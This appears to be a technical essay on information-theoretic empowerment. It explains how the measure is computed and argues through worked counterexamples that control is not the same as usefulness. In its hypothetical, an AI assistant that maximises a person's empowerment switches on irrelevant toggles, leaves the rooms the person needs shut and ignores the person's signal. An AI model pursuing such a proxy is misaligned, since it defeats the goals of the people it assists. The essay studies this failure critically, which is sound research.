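# Why controllability is not usefulness: counterexamples to empowerment as a general objective

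## What empowerment measures and why it was proposed as a general objective

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its own future. Its value, in bits, reflects how many distinguishable outcomes the agent could reliably bring about from its present situation. An agent that gets the same outcome whatever it does has zero empowerment. One that can choose freely between two outcomes has one bit, and each further doubling of the number of outcomes adds another. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* and developed it the same year in a companion paper, *Empowerment*.

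Designers of artificial agents normally have to specify a goal for each task. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment as a single quantity that could stand in for goals in any creature or machine. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal, have since used it as a reward that needs no task, and psychologists have used it to describe how children explore. The formula has no term for whether anyone wants the outcomes. Its inventors considered this a strength, but the objections to empowerment start with this omission.

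### The loop of action and perception

An agent in this framework has sensors and actuators, and everything else counts as the world. At each time step, the state of the world produces a sensor reading and the agent picks an action. The action and the current state determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state.

Klyubin and colleagues treat the path from an agent's actuators to its sensors as a communication channel of the kind Claude Shannon studied in 1948. The input is a sequence of actions, and the output is a sensor reading some steps later. If an observer could work out the actions from the reading, the agent had control over the reading. By this measure, even an agent with a hundred actions has no control over the world if it always perceives the same result. Outcomes count as different only if the sensors can distinguish them, so the measured value depends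 heavily on the choice of sensors.

Shannon's theory supplies two quantities. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. *Mutual information* is how much observing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. For an action A and a later outcome S′ it is

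I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

where the last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once one knows the action. Take an agent that sets a lamp switch to on or off with equal odds. If the switch always works, the mutual information between switch and lamp is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. With the wire cut it is zero. If the switch works nine times in ten and does the opposite the tenth time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information drops to 0.53 bits. So an outcome that the agent can bring about only unreliably still counts, but for less.

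Mutual information depends on how often the agent uses each action. An agent that never touches a perfectly good switch produces no information with it. *Channel capacity* removes that dependence, because it is the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to later outcomes, starting from a given state s:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′), starting from s

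In the n-step version, A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is the sensor reading right after the last action, and p(a) is a probability distribution over sequences. The number n is called the *horizon*. In the original formulation, the agent chooses the sequence in advance and carries it out without reacting to what it senses along the way, but later versions let it react.

The formula takes a maximum to score a state, not to predict how the agent will behave there. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare the procedure to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that is left, its body. Two agents with the same body in the same place therefore have the same empowerment, even if one is asleep.

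### Counting outcomes on a grid

In a world without chance, each action sequence leads to exactly one outcome, so H(S′ | A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S′). This entropy is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, which the agent can always arrange by choosing its sequences with the right probabilities. *Empowerment*, a review of the early research by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), explains that empowerment is then log₂ N, where N is the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach.

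Klyubin and colleagues' first example is an infinite square grid. An agent can move one cell north, south, east or west or stay where it is, and its sensor reports its position. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 (about 2.32 bits) at a horizon of one step and log₂ 13 (about 3.70 bits) at two. Empowerment is the same across the grid because all cells have the same surroundings.

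Walls change that. Put the same agent on a board of five by five cells, first in a corner and then in the centre, and count:

| Horizon | Cells reachable from the corner | Empowerment in the corner | Cells reachable from the centre | Empowerment in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 3 | 1.58 bits | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| 2 steps | 6 | 2.58 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| 4 steps | 15 | 3.91 bits | 25 | 4.64 bits |
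| 8 steps | 25 | 4.64 bits | 25 | 4.64 bits |

An agent that prefers empowered states will move away from the corner. With a horizon of eight steps, the preference vanishes because the agent can reach anywhere on the board from either place. Whoever calculates empowerment is free to choose the horizon, and a poor choice can erase the differences the measure should detect.

The same calculation works in less regular environments. In a ten-by-ten maze, Klyubin and colleagues found five-step empowerment values between 3.46 and 5.52 bits, so an agent can reach 11 cells in five steps from the worst-placed cell and about 46 from the best-placed.

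### Why the definition takes a maximum

When actions have random effects, their outcomes can overlap, so simply counting outcomes no longer works. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe empowerment as the logarithm of the *effective* number of outcomes an agent can induce. They computed it for a standard test problem, a taxi on a five-by-five grid whose moves go astray 20 per cent of the time. Three-step empowerment ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats (a nat, the unit used with natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits), and was generally low in the corners and high towards the centre. Those values correspond to roughly 5 and 16 non-overlapping outcomes.

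A simpler measure would skip the maximisation, let the agent choose all its actions equally often, and compute the mutual information. Jung and colleagues give an example of why that fails. An agent has 100 actions. Ninety-nine of them lead to state 1, and the last one, a₁₀₀, leads to state 2. The agent plainly has two options. Under uniform choice, however, state 2 comes up only once in a hundred tries, so the outcome is nearly certain in advance and there is little uncertainty for the action to resolve:

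−0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.056 nats

Jung and colleagues round this to about 0.05. The capacity is ln 2 nats (about 0.69), or one bit, which the agent attains by choosing a₁₀₀ half of the time and spreading the other half over the remaining 99 actions. Anyone relying on the 0.05 figure would wrongly conclude that the agent has almost no control.

The standard way to find such a distribution is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with all actions equally likely and measures how far each action's outcomes are from the average outcomes. It then multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of that distance, rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and repeats. In the 100-action case, a single pass is enough. The factor for a₁₀₀ is 1/0.01 = 100, which raises its weight from 0.01 to 1. The factor for each of the other actions is 1/0.99, which raises their combined weight from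 0.99 to 1. After rescaling, the two outcomes are equally likely.

The gap between uniform choice and capacity widens with the horizon. Jung and colleagues also analyzed a three-state world with two actions, in which one state is a dead end the agent can never leave. From a state where the two actions have distinct results, uniform choice gives the equivalent of 2 options at one step but only 1.14 at five steps, because most of the longer action sequences finish in the dead end and become indistinguishable. The capacity stays at 2 at both horizons. The dead end scores zero at every horizon. Proponents emphasize this last property, arguing that death resembles a dead end, so an agent that seeks empowerment will avoid dying without being told to.

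### Being in control and exerting control

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so an agent can score highly without using its options. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a hiker on a mountain. The hiker can climb to the peak and stay there, with every trail still open, or choose a trail and walk down it. Ji and colleagues call the first "being in control" and the second "actively exerting control".

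Suppose a hiker on the peak can either stay there or walk down one of four trails, each to its own valley, and can't climb back up within the horizon. With five possible outcomes, the *potential empowerment* of the peak is log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits, regardless of what the hiker does. *Effective empowerment* is the mutual information between choice and outcome under a particular set of behaviours. It is zero for a hiker who always stays put or always takes the north trail. It is 2 bits for a hiker who picks among the four trails with equal odds, but that hiker ends up in a valley where the potential empowerment may be close to zero. To reach the full 2.32 bits, the hiker would have to choose among all five options, including staying, with equal odds.

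Formally, Ji and colleagues replace the blind action sequence with a *skill*, a complete way of behaving that can react to events along the way. An index Z says which skill the agent has picked, and S⁺ is the state of the world at a randomly drawn later time. For a set of skills π used from a state s,

E_eff(π, s) = I(Z; S⁺)

E_pot(s) = max over π of E_eff(π, s)

Effective empowerment rates a set of skills, while potential empowerment rates a state. The distinction goes back to Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 doctoral thesis at Hertfordshire, but later authors have often blurred it. It matters because many modern methods for teaching agents varied skills maximise effective empowerment from a fixed starting point, and so never search for good starting points. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two measures. It trains skills to estimate how much control each state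 offers, and trains a separate policy to move to the states where those skills score well.

"Empowerment" without an adjective means potential empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined in 2005. An agent that takes it as its objective tries to reach the state with the highest E(s) and stay there. This objective gives the agent options but no reason to use them, so its usefulness depends on whether those options will be good for something later.

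### The case for a universal objective

Empowerment was proposed partly to solve an engineering problem. People who build adaptive systems steer them with utility or fitness functions, and somebody has to design a new one whenever the task, the body or the environment changes. Klyubin and colleagues looked to nature for a way around this. Natural selection works mostly through death, which is a sparse and late signal, and populations are often small. Yet animals cope with situations that selection can hardly have prepared them for one by one. Klyubin and colleagues hypothesized that a "local and universal" utility function helps individuals survive. It would be local in that it needs only knowledge of the next few steps, and universal in that it applies to every species in the same form.

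Klyubin and colleagues wanted a single function to unify such things as the sugar concentration around a bacterium, the social status of a chimpanzee and the money in a person's bank account. More sugar lets the bacterium live longer and reach more places, higher status gives the chimpanzee more choice of mates, and more money lets the person do more things. They concluded that all three are forms of having options. They found the same pattern in the board game Othello, where strategy improved markedly once players discovered the value of "mobility", the number of moves open to a player. Both 2005 papers therefore use the slogan "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

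Later papers added more examples. Salge and colleagues ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not to. Most people immediately say it is, even with no bottle in sight and without having simulated their lives with and without one, so they must be relying on some general sense of preparedness. Jung and colleagues give the example of a goalkeeper facing a penalty kick, who has no idea where the ball will go and stands in the middle of the goal.

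Empowerment has real formal advantages. Computing it requires only a horizon and the probabilities with which actions lead to outcomes, so nobody has to specify a reward. Nobody has to assign a meaning to any sensor or actuator state either, which Klyubin and colleagues called "its greatest power". The same formula applies to a bacterium, a robot dog and an Othello player, and its values remain comparable if the body changes. Early demonstrations also supported the proposal, most notably one in which a simulated cart kept a pole upright although no one had given it that task.

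By 2008 Klyubin and colleagues were presenting empowerment as a "natural candidate for a universal utility". They hedged the claim by saying that organisms probably don't calculate channel capacities, but that evolution might have produced creatures that behave roughly as if they did. They also gave a counterexample. If someone wants a pole to fall to the right, an agent that maximises empowerment will fail because it will hold the pole upright. They replied that the agent can easily let an upright pole drop to the right, but cannot raise a pole that has already fallen. They therefore considered a highly empowered state a "good a priori guess" for where to wait until the agent has a goal.

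This reply shifts the claim from "empowered states are good" to "empowered states are good places to start from", and the second version lasted. Salge and colleagues turned it into the AI Empowerment Hypothesis, which is that empowerment gives an agent a motivation that depends on no task, and that the resulting behaviour helps with a range of goals. They also proposed two biological hypotheses, that organisms without a specific goal act as if to maximise empowerment and that evolution tends to increase it. They wrote that no work so far had settled any of the three. They also advised against using the measure when the desired state is not highly empowered, because an agent that maximises empowerment will not go there.

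The argument rests mostly on examples in which the extra options are useful, though the formula does not require them to be. Sugar, status, money and legal moves in Othello all give access to outcomes that the creature or player has a use for, and people value corkscrews because they like wine. None of these examples tests what happens when the extra options have no use, but *Empowerment*, the companion paper of 2005, describes such a case. An animal lives in total darkness and needs resources to maintain each of its senses. Selection for empowerment would remove its eyes, since nothing the animal does affects what it sees. If the animal could produce a flash of light, however, it would control something its eyes can register, and selection for empowerment would keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not flashing in the dark is "useful" in the ordinary sense. Klyubin and colleagues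 mention this in passing and do not treat it as a problem.

### Usefulness and the question it raises

To judge whether it is a problem, we need a notion of usefulness that is separate from control. Here, a state's usefulness is always relative to a stated goal or set of goals, and means how well an agent could achieve them from that state. For a goal that the agent either attains or misses, a natural measure is the *goal-attainment probability*, the chance that the agent would achieve the goal if it pursued it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) takes this measure from earlier work by Heitzig and Potham. Where success comes in degrees, a *reward function* assigns each state or outcome a number for how good it is for the goal.

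Such measures are centred on goals, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe as "completely absent" from empowerment. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), a study of how children and adults choose their experiments, makes the same observation but does not treat it as a flaw. An agent that seeks empowerment maximises the information between its actions and their outcomes, regardless of the reward those outcomes bring.

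Suppose an agent on the five-by-five board must be on a target cell after two steps. If all 25 cells are equally likely to be the target, an agent starting in the corner can succeed in 6 cases out of 25 (24 per cent), and one starting in the centre can succeed in 13 (52 per cent). The centre therefore has higher empowerment and is also more useful. Now suppose the target is always the corner cell. The agent in the corner succeeds by staying where it is, while the agent in the centre is four steps away and cannot succeed. Empowerment is unchanged, at 2.58 bits in the corner and 3.70 bits in the centre.

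One reversed case does little damage to the hypothesis, which concerns a range of goals, or goals the agent does not know yet, rather than every goal. Salge and colleagues left open in which situations the measure would help with a later task. People who build empowered agents already take precautions. For their experiments in Crafter, a survival game in the style of Minecraft, Ji and colleagues counted only changes in the agent's inventory as outcomes. They warn that an agent might otherwise gain empowerment by disturbing "controllable but meaningless variables". In Crafter, it might have learned to vary its own hunger and health just to have control over them. Ji and colleagues had to decide that the inventory mattered and that precise control over hunger did not, because the formula does not determine which variables matter. It remains open whether a state that offers more bits than another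 is a better position to be in, and for which goals.

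## Control over things that matter to no goal

An agent in Crafter could have raised its empowerment by learning to vary its own hunger, without becoming better at anything a player might want from it. The same can happen wherever an agent controls something that no goal depends on, because empowerment is a channel capacity and the capacities of independent channels add up.

### How extra switches add bits

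Suppose a person controls a thermostat with four settings and a panel of ten lights, each either on or off. The thermostat allows 4 outcomes and the panel allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Any setting can be combined with any pattern of lights, so there are 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 outcomes in total. The person's empowerment is therefore log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits, with 2 from the thermostat and 10 from the lights. If the person cares about the temperature and not about the lights, only the thermostat's 2 bits are useful. If the thermostat broke and someone added three lights to the panel, empowerment would rise to 13 bits, even though the person could no longer control the temperature.

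The same rule holds when the devices are unreliable. Let A₁ and A₂ be the inputs to two devices that don't affect each other, and S₁ and S₂ their outcomes. Then

I(A₁, A₂; S₁, S₂) ≤ I(A₁; S₁) + I(A₂; S₂)

When two devices are separate, the uncertainty that remains about their outcomes once the inputs are known is the sum of the remaining uncertainties for each device. The uncertainty about both outcomes together is at most the sum of the two separate uncertainties, and it equals that sum if the agent chooses the two inputs independently. The combined capacity is therefore the sum of the two capacities. *Entropy production in communication channels* (2023) gives the same result for any number of channels used at the same time. The result also applies to agents with many devices because, as Salge and colleagues point out, several actuators can always be treated as one combined actuator.

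Picking one of N equally likely goals takes only log₂ N bits, so 2 bits are enough for four goals and about 20 for a million. Control over twenty on/off switches also provides 20 bits, even if nobody cares about the switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that human goals are few and coarse compared with the environments people live in. For example, people care whether a room is clean, but not where each particle of dust lies.

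Empowerment excludes some irrelevant features of the world. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) proves that a feature does not affect the calculation if the agent's actions cannot affect it and it makes no difference to what the agent can control. But irrelevant features that the agent *can* control still count in full.

An additive measure of power need not count control over things that matter to no goal. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) require their measure of human power to add up over independent situations, but they define it as the logarithm of an effective number of attainable goals. If a person has no preference about a panel of lights, the panel offers one trivial goal, "any pattern will do", and so contributes log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

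### An assistant that can open the rooms or switch on the board

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues formalized the worry about useless control as a theorem. In their example, a person stands in a hub connected to N rooms and wants to enter one particular room. There is also a board of m toggle switches that are irrelevant to all of the person's goals. At each step the person can try to enter a room, flip one toggle or wait. The person cannot leave a room after entering it.

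An AI assistant shares this environment and does not know which room the person wants. It can either make the toggles respond and leave all the rooms shut, or open the rooms and freeze the toggles. To help, it should open the rooms. Suppose instead that it maximises the person's empowerment, and that there are four rooms, seven toggles and three steps.

Nothing here is random, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole *trajectories*, the full sequences of states, rather than only final states.

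With the board on, the person can flip one of the seven toggles or wait at each step, which gives eight distinguishable actions. Trying a shut door has the same effect as waiting. Over three steps, that makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 trajectories, and log₂ 512 = 9 bits.

With the rooms open, the person can only decide which room to enter and when. Four rooms and three possible times make 12 trajectories, and never entering a room adds one more, so empowerment is log₂ 13, about 3.70 bits.

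So the assistant switches on the board, which scores 5.30 bits higher than opening the rooms, and the person cannot get into any room. With the rooms open, the person could have reached the right one with certainty on the first step. Only 2 of the 3.70 bits for the open rooms are useful, because choosing among four rooms takes 2 bits. The other 1.70 come from the freedom to enter later, which serves none of the goals.

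The margin has no upper limit. In general the two scores are

board: T log₂(m + 1)

rooms: log₂(NT + 1)

where T is the number of steps. Each further step multiplies the number of board trajectories by m + 1, but only adds N trajectories to the count for the rooms. For four rooms, the scores in bits are:

| Steps | Board with 7 toggles | Board with 63 toggles | Rooms open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 2.32 |
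| 3 | 9 | 18 | 3.70 |
| 10 | 30 | 60 | 5.36 |
| 100 | 300 | 600 | 8.65 |

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the board wins at every horizon once it has at least one toggle more than there are rooms. With m ≥ N + 1,

(m + 1)ᵀ ≥ (N + 2)ᵀ ≥ 1 + T(N + 1) > NT + 1

where the middle step is Bernoulli's inequality. Often fewer toggles will do. With four rooms and three steps, two toggles already give 27 trajectories against 13.

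Counting whole trajectories gives larger numbers but doesn't change the ranking. The original 2005 formula counts only final states. In three steps the person can leave up to three of the seven toggles flipped, which gives 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 patterns, or 6 bits. With the rooms open, there are five final positions, the hub and four rooms, which gives 2.32 bits. Under this formula, a longer horizon can raise the board's empowerment only to m bits, because m toggles have 2ᵐ patterns, but adding toggles raises that limit without bound.

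The theorem is also fairly sparing with its toggles. If the person could set all seven at once, the board would be worth 7 bits a step, as with the panel of lights. Allowing one flip at a time brings this down to 3. Shannon had already separated the two cases, as *A Characterization of the Shannon Ordering of Communication Channels* (2017) recounts: in a *product* of channels the sender uses all of them at every step, and in a *sum* the sender uses exactly one. Capacities add in a product. For a sum, *On the Additivity of Optimal Rates* (2024) gives the formula

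C = log₂(2^C₁ + 2^C₂ + …)

A single toggle that one can only flip is a channel with one input, so its capacity is zero and it contributes 2⁰ = 1 to the sum. Seven toggles and the option to wait add up to 8, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An eighth toggle would add only 0.17 bits per step, but the total still grows without limit as the number of toggles increases.

Empowerment harms the person in this example only when the assistant must choose between opening the rooms and switching on the board. If it could do both, it would, because the person would then have 1,280 possible trajectories, or 10.32 bits. But the rooms add only 1.32 bits to the 9 that the board already provides. An assistant that could shut the rooms in exchange for three more toggles would do so, since ten toggles give 1,331 trajectories, or 10.38 bits. Such trade-offs are not rare, because real assistants have limited time,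 energy and screen space.

A designer could also leave the toggles out of the sensors, but would have to know in advance that they don't matter.

### From attaining goals to having control

The example shows that high empowerment does not guarantee any success. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a guarantee in the other direction, that success implies some empowerment, using two intermediate quantities.

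One of them is *goal revelation*, the mutual information between the person's goal and the trajectory, which measures how much someone watching the whole episode could learn about that goal. The other is *realised influence*, the information that flows from actions to states under the person's actual behaviour. It is a version of effective empowerment for people who react to what happens along the way. Its formal name is *directed information*, the sum over steps of the information that the actions so far provide about the next state, beyond what earlier states already provide.

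The result is a chain:

floor from goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment

The floor comes from a guessing game. Suppose the goals exclude one another, are equally likely, and have not been met at the start. Someone who sees the person end up in the third room will guess that the person wanted the third room. If people usually get what they pursue, this guess is usually right, so the trajectory must carry information about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates errors in guessing to remaining uncertainty, says how much. In the simplest version, where c is the average probability of success,

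floor = log₂ N − h(c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1)

and h(c) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability c. The floor is zero if c is no better than chance. For four goals it is 2 bits when the person always succeeds, 1.37 bits at a success rate of 90 per cent, 0.21 bits at 50 per cent and nothing at 25 per cent. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state the floor in terms of Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, and it rises strictly with that measure for anyone who does better than chance.

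Goal revelation cannot exceed realised influence because a goal affects the world only through what the person does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a theorem of James Massey's from 1990 to write the relation as an equation:

realised influence = goal revelation + influence unrelated to the goal

The last term is never negative. It covers randomness in the person's behaviour, such as exploration or indecision, and is zero if the goal determines every action.

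Realised influence cannot exceed empowerment, because empowerment is a maximum over all ways of behaving, including the person's actual behaviour. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) makes the same point about single actions.

Read from right to left, the chain says that too little control rules out success. With one bit of empowerment, a person can attain four such goals at an average rate of at most about 81 per cent. Nothing similar holds from left to right, as the rooms and the toggles show if one lets the person behave in different ways. All values are in bits, for four rooms, seven toggles and three steps:

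| Situation | Floor | Goal revelation | Realised influence | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms open, person heads for the right room | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.70 |
| Rooms shut, person keeps trying the door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Rooms shut, person flips toggles or waits at random | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Rooms shut, person flips a toggle that stands for the goal | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

Someone who keeps trying a shut door without touching the toggles has 9 bits of empowerment but no realised influence, because nothing moves. Someone who flips the toggles at random exerts as much influence as the board allows, but an observer learns nothing about their goal. Someone who uses the toggles to signal their goal in code reveals it completely but still doesn't attain it. An interface that reliably takes people to the wrong room would also reveal their goals without helping them get there.

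A person with four goals can use at most 2 bits to pursue them, however many are available, so the difference between empowerment and goal revelation is not a shortcoming of the person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the term *capacity margin* for the part of empowerment that actual behaviour leaves unused. For the person at the shut door, all 9 bits are margin, and an assistant that maximises empowerment is rewarded for all of them.

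Some results in the table favour an assistant that maximises *effective* empowerment. If the person simply pursues the goal, realised influence is 2 bits with the rooms open and zero with them shut, so this assistant would open the rooms. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) train assistants on an objective of this type and argue that it empowers people to reach the states they want, not just any states.

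Effective empowerment removes this problem only if people act solely on their goals and ignore the toggles. People also fidget, explore and get bored. A person who can't get into any room may well start to play with the board, which raises realised influence to 9 bits. An assistant that learns from such behaviour would then have reason to keep the rooms shut.

### Could the toggles be useful after all?

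A defender of empowerment might reply that controllable things are rarely worthless, because people can use them to communicate. For example, the person and the assistant could agree that the first toggle stands for the first room, the second for the second, and so on.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues answer that signalling can raise goal revelation to at most 2 bits, since there are only four goals to tell apart. The remaining 7 bits of the board's score still serve no goal. While the rooms stay shut, even a perfectly clear signal does not help the person reach their goal.

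The reply does better if the assistant reacts to the signal. Let it keep the board on until the person flips a toggle, and then freeze the board and open the rooms. The person can now reach any room in two steps, so all four goals are attainable. Would an assistant that maximises empowerment choose to behave like this? The number of trajectories depends on when the person flips the toggle:

- A flip at the first step (7 ways) leaves two steps with open rooms, which can go 9 ways, for a total of 63.
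- A flip at the second step leaves one step, which can go 5 ways, for a total of 35.
- A flip at the last step gives 7 trajectories, and no flip at all gives 1.

The total is 106, or 6.73 bits. Simply opening the rooms would have been quicker for the person but gives only 3.70 bits. Keeping them shut gives 9 bits, so the assistant would ignore the signal.

A toggle can be useful as a signal, but only when someone acts on the signal, and maximising empowerment gives the assistant no reason to do so. Once the toggles open doors, they are a means to the person's goals and no longer an example of control over something worthless.

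Another defence of empowerment is that the toggles might matter after all. Uncertainty about goals is a good reason to value some control over things that seem useless, but that value should depend on how likely they are to matter. Suppose the person wants a new pattern on the board, reachable within three flips, with probability p, and otherwise wants one of the rooms. Switching on the board then leads to success with probability p, and opening the rooms with probability 1 − p, so the board is the better choice only if p is above one half. Empowerment doesn't depend on p. It is 9 bits for the board and 3.70 for the rooms whether p is 0.9 or one in a million.

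### How the quantities compare in random environments

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested how closely the quantities in their chain agree in environments not designed to separate them. This addresses a possible objection that rooms and toggles are a special case, and that empowerment tracks usefulness well in ordinary environments.

The experiment used 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person takes a single step by choosing one of eight actions, and each action leads to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. The five outcomes are also the five possible goals. For each goal, the person takes the action most likely to bring it about.

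The chain held in all 50,000 states, as it must. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, average goal revelation 0.497 bits and the average floor 0.274 bits. These values are low, since five goals allow up to 2.32 bits of revelation. Most of the shortfall in revelation, 1.687 bits, came from noise, because different actions often led to the same outcome. Another 0.138 bits were missing because two goals had the same best action in about a third of the states, so an observer couldn't tell which of those goals the person had in mind.

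Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures rank all states in the same order and 0 if they agree on as many pairs of states as they disagree on. Within an environment, τ averaged 0.75 between empowerment and goal revelation, 0.62 between revelation and the floor, and 0.58 between empowerment and the floor. The last figure means that the state with more empowerment also had the higher floor in about 79 per cent of pairs.

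Agreement about the single best state was lower. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same state in 57.8 per cent of environments, and revelation and the floor in 41.8 per cent. Two random picks from the 50 states would agree only 2 per cent of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. Most mismatches were also small. On average, the state with the most revelation ranked at the 98th percentile for empowerment, and the state with the highest floor ranked at the 96th percentile for revelation.

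The correlation between empowerment and revelation fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Even the larger environments are tiny and have a horizon of one step, so it is hard to say how far this trend continues.

The experiment excluded worthless variables by design, which weakens the moderate support it would otherwise give empowerment. Every outcome was a possible goal, so none of the 50,000 states contained anything like the toggle board, and an agent could not gain bits from control that no goal could use. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge this and add that including such variables can reduce the agreement to zero. The figures therefore describe how well the measures agree under favourable conditions, and don't indicate how often useless control misleads an agent in practice.

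A result by Heitzig and Potham shows why this condition matters. They consider a single choice in which every outcome is a goal and the person always takes the best action for the goal at hand. In the simplest version of their measure, power over goals is then at least as large as empowerment. Three bits of empowerment, for example, guarantee that the success probabilities for the goals add up to at least 8. So if every outcome might be a goal, control ensures a minimum of usefulness. With the rooms shut and the board on, the person has 9 bits of empowerment, but the success probabilities add up to zero because the only goals are the four rooms.

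Myers and colleagues rely on a similar condition when they relate effective empowerment to reward. Their bound assumes that the human's possible reward functions are spread uniformly over all states. In the example, this would make a pattern on the board as likely to matter to the person as a room. If the person cares only about the rooms, the assumption is false and the bound does not apply.

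## Noisy televisions: random, triggered and freely chosen pictures

The best-known example of a worthless attraction is a television. Researchers who build curious agents have known since the early 1990s that an agent rewarded for seeing things it cannot predict may keep watching a screen full of static. A television offers many outcomes but no progress towards any goal. Whether the same objection applies to empowerment depends on what the agent can do to the screen. The pictures may change at random regardless of the agent, a button may bring up a random picture, or a remote control may let the agent choose any picture. With 1,000 pictures, empowerment is zero in the first case, about one bit in the second and almost ten bits in the third.

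### A screen that shows random pictures

Curious agents usually reward themselves for *prediction error*. The agent learns a model that predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and it earns more when the prediction is worse. Predictions tend to be bad in unfamiliar places, so the agent goes there, learns to predict what happens, and moves on. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with no other reward than this. In its general form, the reward is

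reward = −log p(next observation | current observation, action)

where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.

Rewarding surprise works as long as the surprises come from the agent's ignorance. Suppose a screen shows one of 1,000 pictures at each step, all equally likely, whatever the agent does. The best possible model gives each picture a probability of 1/1,000, so the agent receives a reward of log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits at every step, however long it watches. It receives no reward in a corridor it already knows. Burda and colleagues state the general rule that, with a perfect model, the expected reward is the entropy of the transition, so the agent seeks out the transitions with the highest entropy.

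Empowerment subtracts exactly the part that curiosity pays for. The picture has an entropy of 9.97 bits, but knowing the agent's actions doesn't help anyone guess it, so all 9.97 bits of uncertainty remain:

I(A; S′) = 9.97 − 9.97 = 0

This holds for every way of choosing the actions, so the capacity is zero too. If the television chose at random from a million pictures, both terms would rise equally and their difference would still be zero.

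Trained agents have behaved accordingly. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) trained an agent to maximise the mutual information between the behaviour it chooses and the observation it ends up with. On a grid of 25 by 25 cells divided into four rooms, with 25 steps to move, the agent reached 6.0 nats of empowerment, or about 403 distinguishable end points. The paper then added two randomly moving objects that the agent could see but not influence, like falling leaves or traffic. The agent reached the same empowerment with and without them.

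The original noisy television is therefore not an objection to empowerment, although learned estimates of empowerment have separate problems with tiny differences between outcomes.

### A button that summons a random picture

The triggered television has a button that the agent can press. If the agent doesn't press it, the picture stays the same. If it does, one of the other 999 pictures appears, all equally likely. The agent controls whether the picture changes, but not which picture replaces it.

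Suppose the agent presses half of the time. An observer who doesn't know its choice faces one bit of uncertainty about whether the picture will change and, in half of the cases, a further log₂ 999 ≈ 9.96 bits about which picture will appear. Someone who does know the choice is left with only the second part:

H(S′) = 1 + ½ log₂ 999 ≈ 5.98 bits

H(S′ | A) = ½ log₂ 999 ≈ 4.98 bits

The difference is exactly 1 bit, regardless of the number of pictures. No other pressing frequency gives more, because a single choice between two actions can carry at most one bit.

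If the button can also bring up the picture already on the screen, an unchanged screen no longer proves that the agent left the button alone, so the capacity falls below one bit. It is 0.994 bits with 1,000 pictures, 0.76 with ten and 0.32 with two.

A curious agent, by contrast, gets a reward of 9.96 bits each time it presses the same button and none when it doesn't. It therefore presses at every step, which leaves it with an effective empowerment of zero.

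The figure of one bit applies when the agent presses once or decides in advance how often to press. An agent that watches the screen can do better by pressing until the picture it wants comes up. With ten pictures, each press has a one-in-nine chance of success, so 20 presses are enough about nine times in ten. By Fano's inequality, this gives the agent at least 2.6 of the 3.32 bits it would have if it could choose freely. With 1,000 pictures, 20 presses find the right one only 2 per cent of the time. Triggered noise therefore gets closer to real control as the number of pictures falls and the time available grows.

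The most famous noisy-television experiment used a screen of this type. Burda and colleagues had not noticed a problem with randomness in their games, so they built a three-dimensional maze to produce one. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the room furthest from the goal. An agent rewarded only at the goal never found it. With curiosity added, agents typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television to the maze and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training.

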